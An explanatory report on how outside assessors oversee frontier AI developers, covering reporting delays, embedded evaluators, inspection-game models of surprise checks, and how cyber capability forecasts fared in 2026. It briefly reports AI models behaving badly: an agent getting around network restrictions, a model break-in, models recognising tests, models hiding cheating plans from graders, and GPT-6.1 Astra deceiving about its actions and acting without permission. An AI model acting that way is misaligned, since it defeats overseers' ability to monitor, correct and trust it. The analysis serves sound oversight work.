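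| Anthropic's models had plausibly passed an early warning threshold | By 15 July 2026 | 5 November, in METR's review | At least 113 days |
| Anthropic's progress sped up | From October 2025 | 5 November 2026, in METR's independent estimate | About 13 months |

These delays have different causes. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened, and told the government between 10 and 40 days later. A rule requiring immediate notification would have shortened the 84-day delay by at most 40 days, because OpenAI itself didn't know about the incident for the rest of that time. Anthropic also took until August to find the break-in that an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Better monitoring might have shortened those months, but faster reporting would not have.

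The 13-month delay is partly statistical, because a change in the pace of progress becomes clear only after a company has trained several models since the change. An evaluator who announced a change after the first model would often be wrong. Anthropic had also published weaker evidence of the speed-up before METR confirmed it.

An outside assessor has to include such delays in the safety margin, along with the interval between assessments and the time for installing safeguards. In the earlier example with a 40-hour threshold, half-yearly assessments and an 89-day doubling time, the alert had to be set at 4.9 hours. If the outsider receives each result 84 days late, the alert has to be lowered to about 2.5 hours.

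Court cases may slowly reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His allegation doesn't establish how many of the incidents would have changed an estimate of dangerous capabilities.

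### What employees can disclose

Employees can know about a new method or a change of priorities long before it affects a published model. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes that are narrow in scope and report to the verifier in confidence, but note that success depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% when 100 people know and about 10% when five know. Staff are therefore more likely to expose a large secret training run than an idea shared by a few researchers.

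Whistleblower programmes are also better at exposing concealment than at revealing unexpected advances. Researchers who find a better algorithm have broken no rule, so they have nothing to report, and they usually have a duty to protect the discovery as a trade secret. An assessor therefore needs permission to ask about ordinary innovation.

Even permitted conversations with outside evaluators can be risky for employees. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni also said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and points to its commitment to work with outside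 assessors. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and evaluators may wrongly take the silence as reassurance.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in. Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access".

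By December, OpenAI had published the more detailed plans. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies the inner workings of models. Depending on the project, OpenAI offers access to model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

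| Assessor | Planned work at OpenAI | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Transluce | Six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
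| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower scope than METR's own proposal for such work |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

People with this access can see changes that are not visible from outside the developer. They can learn from checkpoints that an ability appeared partway through a training run, and from source code that the developer is using a new training method. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to cover training, evaluation and internal deployment, so the team could notice problems in a model that customers never receive.

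All four projects are about whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. An assessor could learn in passing that OpenAI has changed course, but none of the published plans includes an estimate of how fast dangerous capabilities are growing.

METR's study comes closer to what a forecaster needs, because METR used its access to examine Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that this work began well before the pledge about embedded evaluators and is separate from it.

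Anthropic's first partner in its pledge of embedded evaluation is the consulting company Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators follow training and the decisions behind it. When Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, it was still working out many of the details.

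The longer projects could ease a serious shortage of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days in total on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The three had at most 18 working days between them, while Apollo's six people would have around 500 over four months if they work full time.

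Results will take a while. Transluce's six weeks run into mid-January 2027, and Apollo Research's four months would last until mid-March even if it started on the day of the announcement. Reviews for confidential information could then delay publication.

### Independence and secrecy

Critics can measure these arrangements against AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter asks companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work, along with editorial control and protection from retaliation. It also asks them to limit redactions in time and restrict them to critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

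OpenAI's pilots fall short on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees point out what evaluators are missing.

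OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI instead presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement the company signed the same month.

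Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and sets different terms for each group. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable if the screening stays within those limits, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

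Money is a bigger issue in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. The open letter, however, rules out other significant business between evaluator and developer. Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It has also held talks with METR, which would cover its own costs. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

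The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts and said it redacts only confidential information.

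The restriction on internal-only models damages forecasting most, because a change of course shows up in them first. Transluce will examine at least one such model and give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, but the public will get results only for released models. A company can protect its methods without going that far. Anthropic redacted some material but still let METR publish its estimate of the speed-up, whereas Transluce's terms would keep a comparable finding about an internal-only model private.

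## Choosing tests and dates when the developer reacts

An assessor with good access still has to decide what to test and when, and a developer that knows both in advance can react to them. It can change its score without changing the ability being tested, and it can do its most worrying work at another time. A team may produce both effects without thinking about the assessor, by tuning its models against familiar tests and releasing products on a commercial schedule.

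### What happens to a test that everyone knows

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer half of all questions of a certain kind correctly in the long run. On a test of 100 such questions, the best version will score about 59 if luck varies independently between versions. If the team keeps that version, it has a model no more capable than the others, which would probably score about 50 on 100 new questions. If the test measures a dangerous capability and the team instead keeps the version that looks safest, that version's score will be about 41.

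Researchers can check whether reuse has damaged a test by writing a fresh version of it. Recht and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for a set of images that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that led on the old images generally led on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, not to reuse. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some families of language models did noticeably worse on them, which shows that reuse can damage a test, but the leading models of the time mostly did not.

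Meta's conduct in April 2025 is harder to classify. It entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes, but released a different version for general use. Meta had described the entry as experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made the customisation clearer. Whatever Meta intended, this was ordinary optimisation that misled some readers.

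These cases all come from tests on which developers want high scores. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score is more convenient and also easier to produce, because a developer only has to put less work into elicitation. Evidence that companies do this on purpose is weak. The incidents of 2026 include late disclosures, models that recognised tests and classifiers that weren't running, but none establishes that a company set out to deceive an assessor. OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence went against the incentive to score low.

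There is no good evidence that developers schedule work to evade assessments, but they can clearly move large pieces of work by several weeks. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Both companies slowed down, but a developer could use the same flexibility to avoid an assessment.

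### Training against the test

Tests of a model's behaviour are especially vulnerable to optimisation because developers train the behaviour that the tests measure. METR worries that later models might learn to avoid detection. If training penalises a model whenever a grader finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing the plan down.

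OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines also recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress.

New tests can have the same problem if developers build them from known failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used what it had learned to write new evaluations and improve the model's alignment. This was sensible, but a good score on the new evaluations would mainly show that OpenAI had fixed the failures it knew about, unless it had kept some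 of those cases out of training.

The choice of measure matters too. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human capabilities, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide where the limits should fall. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

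Perplexity has the advantage of changing smoothly as models improve, but a limit based on it alone would be easy to get around. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer near the limit could therefore, perhaps entirely lawfully, focus on reasoning and make its models more capable without changing their measured perplexity. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. A shared limit would require someone other than the developer to choose the text used to measure perplexity and keep it secret.

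### The inspection game

Game theorists studied a similar problem during the Cold War. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), the mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled an inspector who has fewer inspections than a state has chances to break a treaty. Such models became known as inspection games.

The simplest version has one occasion. A developer can keep a commitment or break it. Let *G* be its gain from an undetected breach, *C* its loss if the assessor catches it, and *p* the detection probability. If compliance is worth zero, a breach is worth on average:

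(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *C*

Compliance is at least as good when this is zero or less, which means:

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *C*)

If *G* is 1 and *C* is 4, the assessor needs a 20% chance of detecting a breach. An assessor whose tests miss half of all breaches would therefore have to check 40% of the time.

False alarms raise the share of breaches the assessor must catch, because a developer that might be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If a compliant developer has a 5% chance of wrongly suffering the loss, the assessor has to catch 24% of breaches.

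Checks cost money, so an assessor who expects the developer to comply will be tempted to skip them, and a developer who sees this will be tempted to stop complying. Michael Maschler (1966) showed that an inspector can do better by committing publicly to an inspection plan. An assessor should publish how often it checks, so that developers believe the checks will happen, but keep the dates secret.

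The game describes a developer that knowingly breaks a commitment, so it doesn't cover ordinary innovation. Checks can still reveal such innovation, but penalties shouldn't deter it. The game also doesn't cover a developer's response to rules, unless the rules forbid that response.

### When being caught costs little

*C* is often small under a voluntary commitment. If the loss is a quarter of the gain, the assessor must detect 80% of breaches. If there is no loss, the developer has no positive reason to comply even if detection is certain.

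Vague wording reduces *C* further, because outsiders have to recognise a breach before they can punish it. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies' frameworks a median overall score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. They found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so they had made no documented commitment to one way of catching their own breaches.

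Developers can also relax some commitments when a rival acts. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. There are reasonable arguments for such a clause, but it could permit conduct that would have been a breach a month earlier.

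Law has begun to add penalties. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Suppose keeping a commitment would delay a product and cost $100 million. If one fine were the only consequence, an assessor would need to detect about 99% of breaches.

A developer can face other consequences besides the fine. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which ITPro describes, could cost far more than a fine. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approves its guardrails, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A company can also lose customers and staff. These consequences are hard to predict, so they deter less effectively than a penalty the developer can count on.

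Governments and companies can also reduce *G*. Much of the gain from cutting corners comes from getting ahead of rivals that don't. According to A News, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. If enforced standards cut the gain from 1 to 0.25 while the loss stayed at 4, the detection probability needed would fall from 20% to about 6%. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national requirements based on capabilities, as Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Such rules benefit a company that means to comply, because it would otherwise bear costs that its rivals could avoid.

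### Known dates and random dates

If a developer knows when checks will happen, the probability of detecting a breach can fall to zero. For example, a developer might run an internal model without the required safeguards for 60 days, leaving nothing for a later check to find. If checks come every 180 days, it can start the day after one check and finish about four months before the next.

Now suppose the assessor checks at random, with every day equally likely and the same average of one check per 180 days. The expected number of checks during the breach is one third, so the chance of no check is *e*^(−1/3), or about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of at least one. With a perfect test, that is enough to deter a developer that would lose four times what it could gain, but not one whose loss and gain are equal.

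For changes that a developer isn't trying to hide, however, random checks are slightly worse.

| Change by the developer | Known checks every 180 days | Random checks at the same average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts 60 days, timed to avoid checks | 0% chance of a check | 28% |
| Lasts 60 days, timing unrelated to checks | 33% | 28% |
| Permanent, timing unrelated to checks | Average wait of 90 days, never more than 180 | Average wait of 180 days, with no upper limit |

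Random checks can bunch together and leave long gaps. There is about a 14% chance that no check takes place in a given 360-day period, and on METR's fastest trend the time horizon would grow about 16-fold in that time. An assessor worried mainly about ordinary innovation should therefore keep checking on fixed dates. One that is also worried about concealment can keep the fixed dates and add random checks.

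A fixed quota weakens surprise checks, because a developer that sees the quota used up knows that no more are coming. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the developer gains 1 from an undetected breach, loses 1 if caught, and can see whether the inspection happened in the first period. If it knows the inspection date in advance, it breaks the rule in the other period and gains 1. The inspector's best plan is to inspect the first period with a probability of one third, which cuts the developer's expected gain to one third. The inspector can't cut it to zero, because after an early inspection the developer can safely break the rule in the second period. An assessor can avoid this problem by making each check independent of the last, but it will then sometimes exceed its budget.

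The inspection formula also gives the average interval between random checks that would deter the 60-day breach, again with a perfect test.

| Loss if caught, relative to the gain | Detection probability needed | Longest average interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | 269 days |
| Equal | 50% | 87 days |
| One quarter | 80% | 37 days |
| One hundredth | 99% | 13 days |

If the test detects only half of the breaches it could find, the intervals between checks must be half as long. A weak penalty would require almost continuous checks, so raising the penalty *C* may be cheaper than sending more inspectors.

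### What surprise checks cost

A surprise check needs staff, computing accounts and permissions to be ready in advance. Setting up access already slows METR's ordinary evaluations, and if the developer has to arrange access for a surprise check, the developer gets the warning that random timing was supposed to prevent. The assessor therefore needs permanent access, which developers have been reluctant to give.

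Developers object to giving outside testers remote access mainly because it puts trade secrets at risk, which is also their main objection to embedded evaluators. A newer objection is security. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and a remote connection could create the kind of gap that the isolation is meant to close. Assessors could avoid this by working on the developer's own machines, but then they would depend on the developer for their tools.

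Staff would also need clear rules about what they could tell an assessor who arrived unannounced. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni complained in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company's rules were unclear. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

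Good records would reduce the need for surprise assessments. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for records of what agents do during training, such as accounts where nobody can alter a file once it is written. An assessor who can read six months of such records doesn't have to arrive during the 60-day breach, because even a check on a known date covers the whole period. This works only if the system records everything that matters. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, the setting that disabled the classifiers had also disabled logging. A random check could simply confirm that the logs are complete, which would take much less time than a full assessment.

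### Fresh tests, triggers and wider margins

An assessor can also keep the date predictable but make the test harder to prepare for by using a held-out test, made up of questions the developer has never seen. Suppose a developer wants its model to look weak, and the model scores 40% on the known questions for a dangerous capability and 55% on equally hard held-out ones. With 200 questions in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap would show that the known test understates the model's ability, but not whether the developer intended this.

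Held-out questions become less useful with each assessment, because the developer learns something from the results and may see the questions when the tests run on its computers. Replacing all the questions makes results hard to compare between cycles. An assessor can keep a private core for comparison and replace the rest, but for biology each new set needs experts to write the questions and people to provide baseline scores. New questions also can't correct a poor threat model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a proxy gives strong evidence of safety only if a system must succeed at it to succeed at the dangerous task, and keeping the proxy secret doesn't ensure that.

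Checks triggered by a change of method are better suited to ordinary innovation because they start when a developer adopts a new training technique, instead of up to six months later. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has accepted a version of this under EU rules and must revise a model's report if later training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. But the developer has to recognise the change and admit to it, so these checks give little protection against concealment.

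Barnett and Thiergart propose a rule that could make triggers easier to enforce. Regulators would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, except where publication would itself be dangerous, and outside experts would review them. Development of high-risk systems would stop if the justifications were inadequate. An assessor could then treat any change that undermines a listed assumption as grounds for a new check. But they think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict regulator might have to halt development at once.

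A wider safety margin can be set without surprise assessments or judgements about the developer's motives. If a developer could keep a change out of one half-yearly check, the margin would have to cover two intervals plus the 90 days needed for safeguards. In the earlier example with a 40-hour threshold and an 89-day doubling time, the alert level would fall from 4.9 hours to about 1.2. The developer would have to prepare safeguards much earlier, perhaps for models that never become dangerous. A wider margin also does not protect against false scores, because a developer could submit a model weakened enough to stay below even the lower alert level.

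### Reviews before each stage

A developer can't easily schedule work between checks if the work itself triggers a check. OpenAI has moved toward such triggers since the Hugging Face breach by requiring more evidence before it continues training or gives a model wider access.

Part of that evidence is meant to take the form of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. Stelling and colleagues explain that, for frontier AI, the argument is typically that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

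On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, but The Indian Express notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment.

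As Mowshowitz outlines it, the documentation should include reviews of the training data, worst-case stress tests, and checks on whether the model is gaming its evaluations. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run, and there is a formal place for dissent. He considers the list a large improvement if OpenAI fully carries it out, but would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it; otherwise, good containment could make a model seem better behaved than it is.

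In November, OpenAI described how it now manages the later stages. A model begins in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in isolated environments. It can then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model advances. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and the board's safety committee may oversee them, but OpenAI didn't commit to either happening every time.

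These controls appear to have slowed OpenAI down. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, it later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further.

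Such retraining is reasonable, but as with choosing among 20 versions, one version may eventually pass by luck. The review after a failure therefore needs some tests that nobody used to guide the retraining.

Stage reviews also miss changes within a stage, such as new software that might make a model already in internal use much more capable. And a review can only use tests that exist at the time. The long-running model of July 2026 showed its new failures during internal use, after OpenAI's existing tests had missed them. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which should help it notice such failures sooner.

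Outsiders can see that OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, but they have only the company's word for its training pauses, and they can't tell whether a model passed its review before moving into internal use. The new embedded evaluators will see more. Apollo Research, for example, plans to study whether models undermine controls, which a safety case would need to address. But Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

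OpenAI could make its reviews easier to verify without publishing trade secrets. It could deposit each safety case with an outside body before the run continues, and each review before the model advances, so that no one could dispute the dates. The outside body could then choose some of these documents at random to examine in full. If it examined one in five and always recognised a missing or false document, it would achieve the 20% chance of detection needed to deter a developer that stands to lose four times what it could gain.

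## How past forecasts of dangerous capabilities turned out

An assessor still has to forecast how much could change between checks, however well it times them. By December 2026, some forecasts had come due and could be compared with what happened. The largest group was forecasts of test scores. Only a handful were forecasts of dangerous capability, mostly about cyberattacks, and almost none were forecasts of harm.

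### How to judge a series of forecasts

The obvious check is to compare each forecast with its outcome. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, a common penalty is the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% gets a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is, because events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five. It takes many questions to find out whether the events a forecaster puts at 20% happen that often.

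Another check looks at how the forecaster changes its mind. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a threshold crossing at 30% but fully expects to say 50% after the next round of tests. It already has a reason to say 50%. If *p*₁ is the present forecast and *p*₂ the next one, then on average, given what the forecaster knows now:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = 0

Individual revisions can be large, but nobody should be able to predict their direction on average. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is updating too slowly, but a short run could easily be chance. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, two in a row will agree in direction half the time, three a quarter of the time and six about 3% of the time.

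Counting how many revisions go up or down can also mislead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model will cross a capability threshold within a year, and no sign of it appears beforehand. The forecaster should lower the estimate slightly after each quiet month, so four times out of five, every revision that year is downward. The revisions still average zero, because in the remaining cases the forecast jumps to 100%. A fair test therefore has to consider the size of the revisions and include cases where the threshold was crossed.

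### The cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability much as METR measures software ability. It gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes.

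In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published the figure in December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate to 4.7 months. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both" trends.

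The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, based on 291 tasks. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its task lengths aren't comparable with AISI's, but the growth rates are.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
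| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, data since 2019 | 9.8 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, data since 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |

An assessor who planned for ability to double every eight months, when it was doubling every 4.7 months, would have fallen about four months behind after half a year. The assessor would also have set the alert too high. With assessments every 180 days and 90 days to install safeguards, an eight-month doubling time gives an alert at 46% of the threshold, while the actual rate requires one at 27%. A model just below the 46% alert would reach the threshold in about 159 days, three weeks before the next assessment and almost four months before the safeguards were ready.

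Nobody can calculate how far the models of May 2026 exceeded the trend, because the tests were too easy for them. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

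The token limit also affects the level of danger. When Lyptus raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, with no change to the model. On Lyptus's recent trend, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

The eight-month rate was too low to use in preparing for the next six months. AISI says that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction", so scoring it as one is slightly unfair. But AISI tracks the pace partly to help governments prepare, and anyone preparing has to assume some rate of growth.

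It is harder to say whether AISI was also updating too slowly. Two revisions would go in the same direction about half the time by chance, and the estimates probably share much of their data. The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

### A test that AISI expected to last

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

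An early version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three attempts out of ten, and a later version succeeded in six. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce an improvement at least that large about 18% of the time. But the later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three attempts out of ten. An assessor who had tested only the early version would have had an outdated result within weeks, even though the developer hadn't introduced a new model.

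AISI responded by building harder ranges. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* gives a similar account.

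The prediction failed the first time AISI used the range. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so a model with this ability was in use almost four months before AISI's prediction period ended.

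This is the clearest case of a stated forecast about a dangerous capability that turned out wrong. It would be more informative if AISI had published a probability. If AISI had been 90% sure that no model would solve the range, its Brier score would be 0.81, which is very poor. At 60%, the score would be 0.36, which any forecaster should expect occasionally.

The test was also easier in one respect than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range had automated defences but no human security team, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections and the models' own safeguards. Because of the router fault, the models didn't face quite the test that AISI had made its prediction about. The fault can't fully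 explain why they succeeded, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the attack could improve the results. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

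The run of upward revisions has continued. AISI revised its cyber forecasts upward throughout 2026, and progress still outpaced them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. This makes slow updating a more plausible explanation for the run than it was in May, though the revisions all come from one institute in one unusually fast year. A forecaster who sees such a run should raise the next estimate by more than the latest results alone would suggest, and keep doing so until the errors fall in both directions.

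### OpenAI's cyber designations

OpenAI's warnings about its own models have a better record. In December 2025, it said that some upcoming systems might reach its High level for cyber capability. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI based this warning on a jump in scores on capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden code to find), from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

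In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber, about two months after it had warned of models at that level. In August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and less than four weeks later, on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had.

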